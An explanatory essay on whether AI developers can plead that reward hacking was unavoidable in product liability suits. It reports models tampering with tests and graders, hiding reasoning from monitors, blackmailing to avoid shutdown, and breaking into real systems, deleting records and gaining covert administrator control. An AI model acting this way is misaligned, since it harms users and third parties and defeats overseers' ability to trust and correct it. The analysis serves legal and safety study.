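# State-of-the-art and development-risk defenses for unsolved AI alignment problems

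## The defense and the terms it uses

In product liability law, a maker whose product has injured someone can raise a state-of-the-art defense by arguing either that nobody knew how to make the product safer at the time of sale, or that nobody could have known it was dangerous. Courts use "state of the art" for both arguments, but a maker that knew of a danger nobody could remove can make only the first. European law has a narrower development-risks defense, which frees a maker from liability if it proves that no available knowledge could have revealed the defect. American law also recognizes the unavoidably unsafe product, which nobody can make safe for its intended use but which is worth selling with proper warnings.

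Developers of AI models have reason to use such arguments because alignment, the work of getting an AI system to do what people intend, remains partly unsolved. One unsolved problem is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task as intended. If a model injures someone this way, its developer may argue that the tendency was known but that nobody yet knows how to eliminate it. The strength of that argument depends on what the injured person has to prove and on what exactly the developer did not know or could not do.

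### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a programmer tells a coding agent, an AI model that writes and edits software on its own, to make a clinic's dose calculator pass its tests. The tests compare the calculator's output with the correct doses. The agent alters the tests so that wrong doses pass. The clinic relies on the calculator, and a patient receives an overdose. Before releasing the agent, its developer had measured such tampering in 2% of hard tasks, and no training method brought the figure to zero.

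If each hard task independently carries a 2% chance of tampering, a customer who sets 35 of them has a roughly even chance of at least one case (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51), and a customer who sets 100 has about an 87% chance. A developer with thousands of customers can be practically certain that tampering will happen somewhere, but it cannot predict where, and most of the incidents will probably hurt nobody.

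### The developer's argument

If the patient sues, the developer's best defense starts with the argument that it did no worse than its rivals. It would say that every model of this type occasionally tampers with tests, so the programmer could not have bought one that doesn't.

The developer can also argue that there was no fix it neglected, and some legal writing on AI accepts much of this argument. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that it may be impossible to identify and mitigate a design defect in an AI system, and treats this as the alignment problem in terms of liability. It contrasts AI with dynamite, which has well-known dangers and existing safety measures. AI also changes so fast that a fix for last year's models may not work on current ones.

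The developer then points to the value of the product. Coding agents do useful work for many people who never pay the developer for it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence law as the main basis for AI liability and worries that stricter rules would suppress such benefits. A developer that pays for all the harm its models cause but receives only part of their benefit has a reason to hold back models that would benefit society overall.

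The developer's last argument is that further precautions were impossible. One standard justification for product liability is that the threat of damages makes companies take precautions that are worth their cost. If no further precaution exists, the developer argues, a judgment against it changes nobody's behavior. The judgment may even do harm, because the 2% figure that the patient's lawyers will show the jury exists only because the developer looked for it. Ramakrishnan does not accept the defense but shares the concern that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models.

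This argument is serious, and an opponent can accept nearly every step of it. Its weak point is the move from "we could not remove the tendency" to "we could not have prevented the injury". The developer could have warned its customers about tampering, barred the agent from medical software, made test files read-only during a job, or kept the model off the market. None of these measures requires a breakthrough in alignment research, and making the files read-only would take little work.

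So far, this pure form of the defense appears more in legal theory than in litigation. Ramakrishnan searched and found no case in which an AI developer, sued over a model's dangerously misaligned behavior, had pleaded that the behavior was impossible to predict or prevent.

### Defect, strict liability and negligence

An injured person can sue the maker of a product in two main ways. Negligence is liability for failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Strict liability is liability for a defective product without proof that the maker was careless. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, traces strict liability to the mid-20th century, when mass production meant that ordinary buyers could no longer see how products were made. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose "Restatements" summarize the law but are not binding,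 endorsed strict liability in 1965 in section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Most states adopted the section. It applies even where the seller "has exercised all possible care", according to the text reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*.

Those words leave room for a plea that nobody could have done better, because strict liability requires a defect, meaning a flaw in design, manufacture or warnings that makes a maker liable for its product. Products that work as they should can still hurt people. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* gives the example of a car that crashed into a bicycle shop with apparently nothing wrong with it. The Institute's Restatement (Third) of 1998 sorts defects into three types, and the developer's plea has a different effect on each.

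A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. Sharkey's example is a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes because of a hairline fracture in the glass. Having taken care is no defense to this kind of claim, so claimants would like every accident to count as a manufacturing defect, and courts enforce the limits of the category. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI excerpts, a jury had awarded $215,380 to the owner of a pickup truck whose rear axle came apart. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The jury might have been faulting the design instead, and a design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

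In design-defect cases, the defense bears directly on whether the product was defective. Under the Restatement (Third), a design is defective when a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible safer version of the product, could have reduced the foreseeable risks, and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. If no such version existed, the design was not defective and strict liability does not apply. Sharkey reports that this demanding test has not spread widely. Most courts use some form of the risk-utility test, which weighs a product's dangers against its benefits and the cost of making it safer. Under that test, the absence of a fix helps the developer, but a jury may still find the product too dangerous for the benefits it offers.

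The defense has almost no bearing on failure-to-warn claims, which depend on whether reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk. A developer that cannot fix test tampering can still tell customers that it happens in one hard task out of fifty.

It therefore matters which type of defect the dose-calculator case involves, and scholars disagree. Ramakrishnan thinks malfunctions of this sort are probably not manufacturing defects, because the programmer's copy of the model is the same as every other customer's. That would make the tampering a question of design. Mark Geistfeld, in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* (2026), reads the Restatement (Third) as supporting the opposite conclusion. An airbag's specification is a list of physical triggers, so an airbag that fires as specified has not malfunctioned even if the passenger is hurt. The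 specification for an AI safety measure is usually the safe outcome itself, such as "do not crash", so every failure departs from what the maker intended and leads to strict liability, however unavoidable it was. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" and wants courts to ask instead whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned do not expect zero risk.

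In the clinic case, "do not alter the tests" looks like this kind of outcome-based specification. On Geistfeld's reading of the current text, the developer loses whatever the state of alignment research. Under the rule Geistfeld prefers, the developer would probably also lose if it had not disclosed the 2%, but it would have a real answer to the claim if it had warned. The lack of a fix matters much only if the case is treated as a design case.

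A negligence claim depends on the developer's conduct. If the patient's complaint is that the developer should have trained the tendency away, showing that nobody could have done so fully answers it. The law professor Gabriel Weil, whose work Ramakrishnan disputes at length, argues more broadly that when harm comes from behaviors that "current science cannot predict or prevent", a court cannot identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, so it cannot find negligence. Weil offers this as a reason to impose strict liability on AI developers, but by the same reasoning, developers would not be liable in a court that applies only negligence.

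Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial residual risk, the risk left after every available precaution, can itself be careless. Lord Reid made this point about cricket in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a case about a ball hit out of a cricket ground. He said in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that people should not play cricket on a ground if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan concedes that courts sometimes refuse to let a jury second-guess the decision to engage in an activity. Few judges, for example, would let a jury find a driver negligent merely for choosing a longer, prettier road. But social norms permit taking the scenic route, and Ramakrishnan sees no similar norm that permits releasing a potentially dangerous AI system because its behavior is hard to control. On this view, a developer that made this argument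 in its defense would risk punitive damages.

That is a forecast about judges and juries, and no AI case has tested it yet. Weil's formula also fits the clinic badly, because the developer had predicted the tampering and quantified it, leaving only the word "prevent" to argue about.

American courts have not settled whether software is a "product". The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property. In *On Software Bugs and Legal Bugs*, Lubin (2025) surveyed all fifty states and found their treatment of software inconsistent. In January 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court declined, 4–3, to decide whether the state's product liability law bars injury claims arising from phone apps (Bloomberg Law, *Split Ohio High Court Won’t Intervene in Uber, Lyft Lawsuit*, 2026). One federal trial court has held that a chatbot is a product, while OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT cannot be one (Law360,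 *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

Negligence applies whether or not product liability does. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent over addictive features. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the court in that case had declined to extend product liability to social media. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, law professor Ryan Calo expects negligence to be the main basis for suing AI makers too, because courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on technology they consider socially useful. If he is right, arguments about the decision to release a system matter more in America than arguments about types of defect.

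### Three kinds of risk

The developer's claim that "nobody could have known about this or stopped it" can describe three different situations, and much of its appeal comes from treating them as the same. *Generic Product Risks*, an article about toxic products such as asbestos, classifies the dangers shared by a whole product line by whether they are known and whether they are avoidable. For AI, it also helps to distinguish a danger in general from its occurrence in a particular case.

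An undiscovered risk is a danger that nobody could have found with the knowledge available when the product was released. The clinic's case would be of this kind if no model had ever tampered with a test and no experiment then available would have exposed the tendency. Sympathy for the maker is strongest here, because it cannot warn about the danger or design around it and has no reason to hold the product back. But the standard is what anyone could have found, so a developer cannot make a discoverable risk count as undiscovered by declining to run the experiment. This somewhat weakens the complaint that the law punishes developers for measuring.

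An undetectable instance is a dangerous unit or run that nobody can tell from the safe ones, even though the general danger is known. Donated blood is the classic example. Litigation Letter reports that in English litigation over hepatitis C, both sides agreed that the existence of the virus in blood generally was known at all relevant times. Suppliers had no way to identify the infected bags. An AI developer can say something similar about the one run in fifty that goes wrong. In the clinic's case the claim is shaky, because nobody checked that run, and comparing the test files before and after the job would have revealed the edit. Subtler kinds of reward hacking may leave no such trace.

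A known risk without a cure is a danger that the developer has observed and measured but that no available method eliminates. The developer of the coding agent is in this position. It cannot eliminate the tendency, but it can publish the 2% figure, limit where customers may use the agent, add checks around it, or delay its release. It can properly claim impossibility only for the risk that would remain after such measures. If making the test files read-only would have prevented the overdose, the overdose was avoidable even though the tendency was not.

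The outcome depends on which of these situations the legal rule excuses. A rule that protects makers from liability for undiscovered risks would not help this developer, which had measured the risk before it sold the agent. A rule that excuses undetectable instances might help if the developer could show that no check would have caught the altered tests. To win on the argument developers would most like to make, it would need a rule that excuses selling a product with a danger its maker had already measured.

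## Reward hacking: a known tendency with no known cure

The test tampering in the clinic example is a by-product of how developers train coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grading program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. No grading program can check directly whether a dose calculator is safe for patients, so developers have it check something simpler, usually whether the code passes a set of tests. Researchers call this measurable stand-in a proxy reward, as opposed to the true reward, which is the result the developer wants. Reward hacking is possible wherever a model can increase the proxy reward without increasing the true reward.

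### How a score can teach cheating

Suppose a model attempts a hard programming task 100 times. In 98 attempts it tries to write working code, and 10 of those pass. In the other two it edits the tests, and both pass. The grading program records 12 passes and cannot distinguish the two that came from edited tests. In a simple form of training, the developer keeps only the attempts that passed and trains the model to produce more like them. Tampering therefore rises from 2% of the attempts to 17% of the training material (2 ÷ 12).

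The imbalance grows as the task gets harder. If only one honest attempt had passed, two-thirds of the material would have come from tampering. If 90 had passed, the share would have been about 2%, and training would barely have favored tampering.

In early cases, models found such exploits by accident. A boat in a racing game circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing the course, and a robot claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human judge thought the claw had grasped it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) traces a progression from these accidents to deliberate cheating. Rogero wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, but the review draws mostly on measurements by developers and independent testers.

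Abandoning reinforcement learning would not remove the problem. Rogero cites a 2018 study of models trained to detect pneumonia from labeled chest X-rays. The models partly learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. This raised their scores, but they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

### What the theorem on proxy rewards proves

A developer that pleads impossibility might cite a mathematical result. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a developer can safely train on a proxy. They define a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write J₁(π) for the true reward that a policy π earns on average and J₂(π) for its proxy reward. The two rewards are "hackable" if there are two policies π and π′ such that

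J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, switching from π′ to π raises the proxy score but makes the real outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because a choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy is never worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, even though the second choice is worth twice as much to the owner.

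This robot has only eight policies, since it either cleans each room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, some unhackable proxy exists that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. The result is different when a model may choose its actions with any probability. Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an "open" set, which roughly means a set where one can adjust the probabilities slightly in every direction without leaving it. On such a set, two unhackable, non-constant rewards must rank all policies identically, so any proxy that leaves something out is hackable.

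The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each action times how often the policy takes it, so each reward can be treated as a vector in the space of these frequencies. Let u be the true reward and v the proxy, both scaled to length 1 after removing the components that no change of policy can affect, and let θ be the angle between them. A small shift of the frequencies in the direction v − u changes the proxy reward in proportion to v·(v − u) = 1 − cos θ and the true reward in proportion to u·(v − u) = cos θ − 1. Unless the vectors point the same way, the first is positive and the second negative, so some small change raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

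The theorem assumes finitely many situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action. Within those limits, its conclusion is hard to avoid. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't help, because that set also contains an open set.

Still, the theorem establishes only that a harmful switch exists somewhere among the possible policies, not whether training will find it or how much damage it would do. It therefore does not show that an injury from a deployed product was unavoidable. A proxy counts as hackable even if it misranks two policies only slightly, or if it fails to reward a dishwashing robot for solving climate change, which the robot is unlikely to do while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee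 of hacking".

The theorem also allows precautions after training. Making the clinic's test files read-only removes every policy that edits them. The theorem still applies to the remaining policies, so some other mismatch between score and outcome will survive, but the overdose in the example depended on a policy that edited the files. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by limiting the possible policies or the amount of optimization, or else use methods that don't optimize a reward. They also recommend validating a policy trained on a learned reward before deploying it. A claimant could use that advice against a developer that ignored it.

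The problem is less absolute under a looser definition of reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a model as reward hacking only when training on the proxy leaves it with a lower true reward than some baseline policy, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a way to correct a proxy and proves that the corrected version is not hackable under this definition. An expert witness who testified that mathematics rules out a safe proxy would have to explain why the stricter definition is right for the case.

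### What developers and testers have measured

Measurements are better evidence than the theorem of what developers knew. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes its tests of OpenAI's o3 model. When asked to write a fast program, o3 instead found the correct answer that the grading program had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing so that the work seemed almost instantaneous. On another task, it replaced the grader with code that always reported success.

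METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks, the rate was more than 43 times as high, or about 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 reward hacked in every run. METR suggests that the model may have cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks were also harder. These figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results in the released version.

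The true rates may have been higher. METR searched for suspicious runs by looking for implausibly high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. On an older model's runs, the two methods together found five cases, but one found only three of them and the other only four.

The behavior also did not look like misunderstanding. After o3 planned the fake fast program, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had done its tasks, even though those people could earn money for high scores.

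OpenAI ran METR's detection program over o3's written reasoning on 2,752 earlier queries and gave METR the 15 most suspicious cases, along with 10 chosen at random. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about reward hacking. Anthropic was already testing for the tendency. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which reports the models' safety tests, lists evaluations for "reward hacking" (Anthropic, 2025).

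*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, gives evidence that reward hacking can lead to other harmful behavior. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. In a product liability case, a developer that treated test tampering as a mere nuisance after November 2025 would find that view harder to defend, because the published results gave it reasons to look for worse behavior.

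Measured rates in 2026 range from less than 0.01% to about 80%:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of attempts at tasks in an early version of a test called MirrorCode, according to Rogero.
- Cursor, which makes coding software, had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a standard programming benchmark. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer, as Rogero reports.
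- The research group Transluce examined transcripts of real coding sessions for false claims of success and for weakened monitoring or review. Rogero reports that nearly 2% of the transcripts contained severe cases.
- In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described a group of unwanted actions that occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. They were aimed at finishing the user's task.

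These figures measure different things. Testers choose hard or poorly guarded tasks because those reveal cheating, whereas most ordinary requests give an agent little opportunity to cheat. A claimant will prefer the 80% figure and a developer the 0.01%, but neither is the probability that an agent will tamper with a medical calculator's tests. Transluce's figure comes from real use and is close to the 2% in the clinic example, although it covers a different mix of behavior.

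A fall in the measured cheating rate can mislead. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports an outside test of Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5.2. The model cheated in about 10% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next lowest, and it almost never cheated in most of the test environments. peralice then added a line to one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

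This was a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. On a separate task with a weak grader, Fable 5.2 still exploited the grader, and peralice's impression was that the model lies and overclaims about as often as Opus 5.5. If the pattern holds, though, a low rate in a developer's own tests is weaker evidence of how the model will behave for customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

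### What lowers the rate

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to cheat. METR tested this on o3, running each prompt 20 times on one research task. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports figures for two newer models on tasks with no honest solution, where a model must either admit failure or cheat.

| Instruction | Model and task | Cheating without it | Cheating with it | Source |
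|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use only methods the designer intended | o3, research task | 80% | 95% | Rogero, from METR |
| Do not cheat | o3, research task | 80% | 80% | Rogero, from METR |
| Do not reward hack | o3, research task | 80% | 70% | Rogero, from METR |
| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible coding | 45.0% | 37.5% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible coding | 37.5% | 20.0% | *Reward Hacking* |
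| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Opus 4.6, impossible computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% | *Reward Hacking* |
| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Mythos Preview, impossible computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% | *Reward Hacking* |

With 20 runs per prompt, the differences for o3 amount to two or three runs and may be chance. METR also told o3 that its program would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and that it should take no shortcuts, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. Mythos Preview responded much better to instructions than o3, but it still cheated on a fifth of the impossible coding problems when instructed not to. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by telling customers to forbid cheating.

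Better graders address the cause of reward hacking. If the model in the worked example had been unable to edit the tests, its two tampered attempts would have failed and training would have discarded them. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that making tests and environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking. But a capable model may find another flaw. When Alibaba's Qwen developers blocked some commands that let agents fetch answers from the code-sharing site GitHub, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

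METR warns that lowering the score of every attempt a monitor flags as cheating rewards the cheating that the monitor misses. It cites experiments in which heavy training against a monitor taught models to evade it. Rogero describes similar results with monitors that read a model's written reasoning, where training against the monitor can lead the model to disguise its reasoning while it continues to hack. METR would rather have developers use the monitor to find and fix the flaw in the grader, which takes more work but does not train the model to hide its cheating.

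In a November 2025 study, Anthropic tested a less intuitive remedy called "inoculation prompting", in which the developer states in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable. A model that exploits the grader is then following instructions, so training does not also reinforce defiance of the developer. According to Rogero, this contained the wider misbehavior better than human-feedback training did. Nobody fully understands why it works, later research has found gaps in it, and the study recommends it only as one layer of protection. Because the method permits reward hacking during training, its success is better evidence that developers can contain the side effects of reward hacking than that they can remove it.

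The most striking success was against a different misbehavior, blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used a test that places models in fictional dilemmas, where some had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, but no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had done so on this test, according to Anthropic's shorter post on the work.

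Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that when the researchers trained a model on good responses, its blackmail rate fell from 22% to 15%, but when the same responses included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. The researchers also trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of material that imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that the advice training reduced misbehavior on the test to about zero, and that training on imitations of the test improved the test score without improving results on separate audits.

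This result weakens any blanket claim that developers cannot train away a dangerous tendency. But blackmail in a story differs from altering a test file at the end of a long programming job, where training may have rewarded the behavior the developer wants to remove. In December 2026, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

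The two positions are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues had found that training on material close to a test generalized poorly, and they developed a kind of training that generalized better. Lindsey's later, more general judgment gives reason to doubt that even the better method works in every setting where customers use a model. For reward hacking, a developer could not rely on the near-zero figure without showing a similar result on coding tasks.

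### Reckless pursuit of a task on real systems

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The incidents are evidence of what a related tendency can do outside a test. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that it builds into released models, as is usual in such exercises.

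Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it failed to find a way to abort its task. An unreleased research model entered outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real.

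Anthropic identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. The models were willing to cause harm to finish the task, and they explained away evidence that would have given them a reason to stop. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly labeled only about 1% of the evidence it encountered as a sign of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

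Both problems resemble reward hacking in that a model pursued a result by means that the person who set the task would reject. They are not reward hacking in the strict sense, because no model had to exploit a flaw in a grader. Anthropic looked for a root cause in its training and found no single one. Biased reasoning appeared in some training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on. The assessment therefore doesn't prove that reward hacking caused the break-ins.

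Anthropic then built simulated versions of the exercises. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how far these rates apply to real systems, because the models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

Instructions again worked imperfectly. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident and reminded the model which systems were in scope, the model stopped at once in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the reminder from the harmful step. Telling the model outright that the target was on the public internet prevented the upload by the original route every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do it.

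Rogero reports a comparable episode at OpenAI. For over two months, the company's models exploited an internal software system, first passing messages to one another and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI discovered this only after a crash in early July 2026. It revoked the access and repaired the flaws but continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterward they attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

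Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and its released products have safeguards that the exercises lacked. This is a fair reply, but it is stronger for break-ins than for altered tests, because the clinic's programmer was an ordinary user with an ordinary task.

### Findings of fact for a court

It is fairly clear when reward hacking became known. OpenAI researchers described the circling boat in 2016, and DeepMind researchers published a collection of similar cases in 2020. By the middle of 2025, METR had documented test tampering in models from more than one leading developer. The developer of a coding agent released after that could hardly call test tampering an undiscovered risk, although it had no known cure.

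The answer is less clear if a court describes the danger more narrowly. Anthropic had reported milder forms of recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier system cards, but its pre-release tests gave no sign of anything as severe as the break-ins. None of those tests combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signals about whether the setting was real. A developer could admit knowing that its models cut corners but deny knowing that they would attack a stranger's database.

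The evidence supports the claim that nobody can eliminate reward hacking, but not the claim that nobody can reduce it. Rogero found no remedy that holds up as models become more capable, and Anthropic writes that reducing reward hacking in training gets harder as models advance. Yet Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as the next-best model in peralice's test. A developer whose agent cheated much more often would have to explain why the developer could not use whatever methods produced the lower rate.

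Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats "known misalignment" separately from the unknown kind. It lists several precautions outside the model that Anthropic already uses in its own work: isolated environments, programs that block dangerous actions, and reviews of proposed code changes. A claimant would ask which of these the developer had offered its customers.

Limited permissions have the strongest support, because they work regardless of how the model reasons. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the exercises had been isolated from the internet as intended. The Qwen and OpenAI cases suggest that the limits have to be broad, because blocking one command or fixing one flaw left other routes open. A model with no connection at all has far fewer routes to try.

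Monitoring works unevenly. Anthropic ran its monitors on records of the incidents and found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behavior reliably. The filters sold with Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents, and the filters in Anthropic's coding product would have stopped two. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterward missed the most serious case, which involved Mythos 5, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled them too. Anthropic already knew what it was looking for, so these results may overstate how well the monitors work. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which leaves less for monitors that rely on written reasoning to check.

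In 2025, METR wrote that a glance at the code usually exposed the cheating, although some cases required expert knowledge and careful reading. When an automated grader flagged cheating in Fable 5.2's work in late 2026, peralice at first thought the grader was mistaken, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the code contained different numbers from the ones the model had reported. Reviewers therefore have to check the work itself. In the clinic's case, that means running the finished calculator against a list of correct doses that the agent never had permission to edit.

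## Vaccines and prescription drugs: the American rule for unavoidably unsafe products

American law already has a rule for sellers who know that their product is dangerous and cannot make it safe. The rule appears in comment k, an explanatory note to section 402A, the American Law Institute's 1965 rule on strict liability. Under comment k, the seller of an unavoidably unsafe product is not strictly liable if the product is worth selling despite its danger and comes with proper warnings.

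The main example in *Comment k*, reprinted in full by the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site (2002), is Pasteur's rabies vaccine. The injections fairly often caused serious harm, but rabies always led to death, so selling the vaccine was still justified. The comment also covers many new or experimental drugs. Doctors have not had time to learn whether such a drug is safe, or perhaps even whether its ingredients are pure, but the experience they do have justifies selling it. An AI developer could make a similar argument about a model that is only a few months old.

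A seller has to meet four conditions:

1. Nobody can make the product safe for its intended and ordinary use "in the present state of human knowledge".
2. The product's benefits justify selling and using it despite the risk.
3. The seller prepared the product properly, so the injury did not come from a bad batch.
4. The seller gave proper directions and warnings.

Comment k ends by describing a seller who has supplied a useful product with "a known but apparently reasonable risk". That description fits reward hacking better than any defense based on ignorance does, because under comment k, knowing about the tampering does not count against the developer. Some courts apply the comment to unknown risks as well as known ones, reasoning that the "known" risk is the overall risk of taking a new drug, including the chance of surprises.

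The Institute never settled the rule's scope. In 1961, a member proposed exempting prescription drugs from section 402A. William Prosser, who was drafting the section, suggested dealing with drugs in the comments instead. The members rejected the exemption, then a motion to state it in a comment. A year later, they approved the section with comment k attached. Courts have disagreed ever since about which drugs comment k covers.

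### California protects every prescription drug

The plaintiffs in the Supreme Court of California's *Brown v. Superior Court* (1988) alleged that the drug DES had injured them in the womb, and that its manufacturers knew it contained a cancer-causing substance and gave no warning. Their mothers had taken DES during pregnancy to prevent miscarriage. At least 69 cases depended on the outcome, and a typical complaint named 170 or more companies.

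The court unanimously chose to protect all prescription drugs under comment k, rather than treat them like any other product or protect only those that a judge found to be unavoidably dangerous. In California, a manufacturer is not strictly liable for a prescription drug's design if it prepared the drug properly and warned of every danger that was known or reasonably knowable to science when it distributed the drug.

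The manufacturers had argued that a drug has no alternative design because its formula is fixed. The court seriously doubted this, because a plaintiff might prove that the manufacturer could have left out a harmful component, or that a less harmful drug also prevented miscarriage. A developer who argues that a model's tendencies are inherent could expect a similar answer.

The public's need for affordable drugs persuaded the court. Earlier strict liability cases had involved construction machinery, a lawnmower and perfume, which make work easier or give pleasure. Drugs relieve suffering and keep people alive, but they unavoidably harm some of the people who take them. The court feared that strict liability would keep good drugs off the market or make them unaffordable. One of its examples was the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A dose cost 11 cents in 1982 and $11.40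 in 1986, of which $8 went into an insurance reserve. Lawsuits over the vaccine rose from one in 1978 to 219 in 1985.

However, prices had risen even though nearly every state already applied comment k. The court took the increases as a reason not to make the law harsher, but they could also mean that comment k was too weak to protect the market by itself. Congress had by then decided that vaccines needed more protection.

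The court was uneasy about giving the makers of thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, the same protection as the makers of penicillin. But it saw no way to separate good drugs from bad ones without a trial over each. Judges might disagree about the same drug, and companies could not know in advance which rule would apply.

Even under this broad protection, manufacturers remain liable for negligence, manufacturing defects and missing warnings. In *Carlin v. Superior Court* (1996), the Supreme Court of California reaffirmed that manufacturers are strictly liable for failing to warn of known or knowable risks. Users must be able to choose between avoiding the product and using it in the least dangerous way, even if the manufacturer thinks it reasonable not to warn them.

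### Idaho decides product by product

Kevin Toner was three months old in 1979 when he received Lederle Laboratories' DTP vaccine. He then developed a rare spinal condition that left him permanently paralyzed from the waist down. A jury rejected his family's strict liability claim but found Lederle negligent and awarded $1,131,200. On appeal, a federal court asked Idaho's highest court whether comment k was part of Idaho law and whether it also protected sellers from negligence claims.

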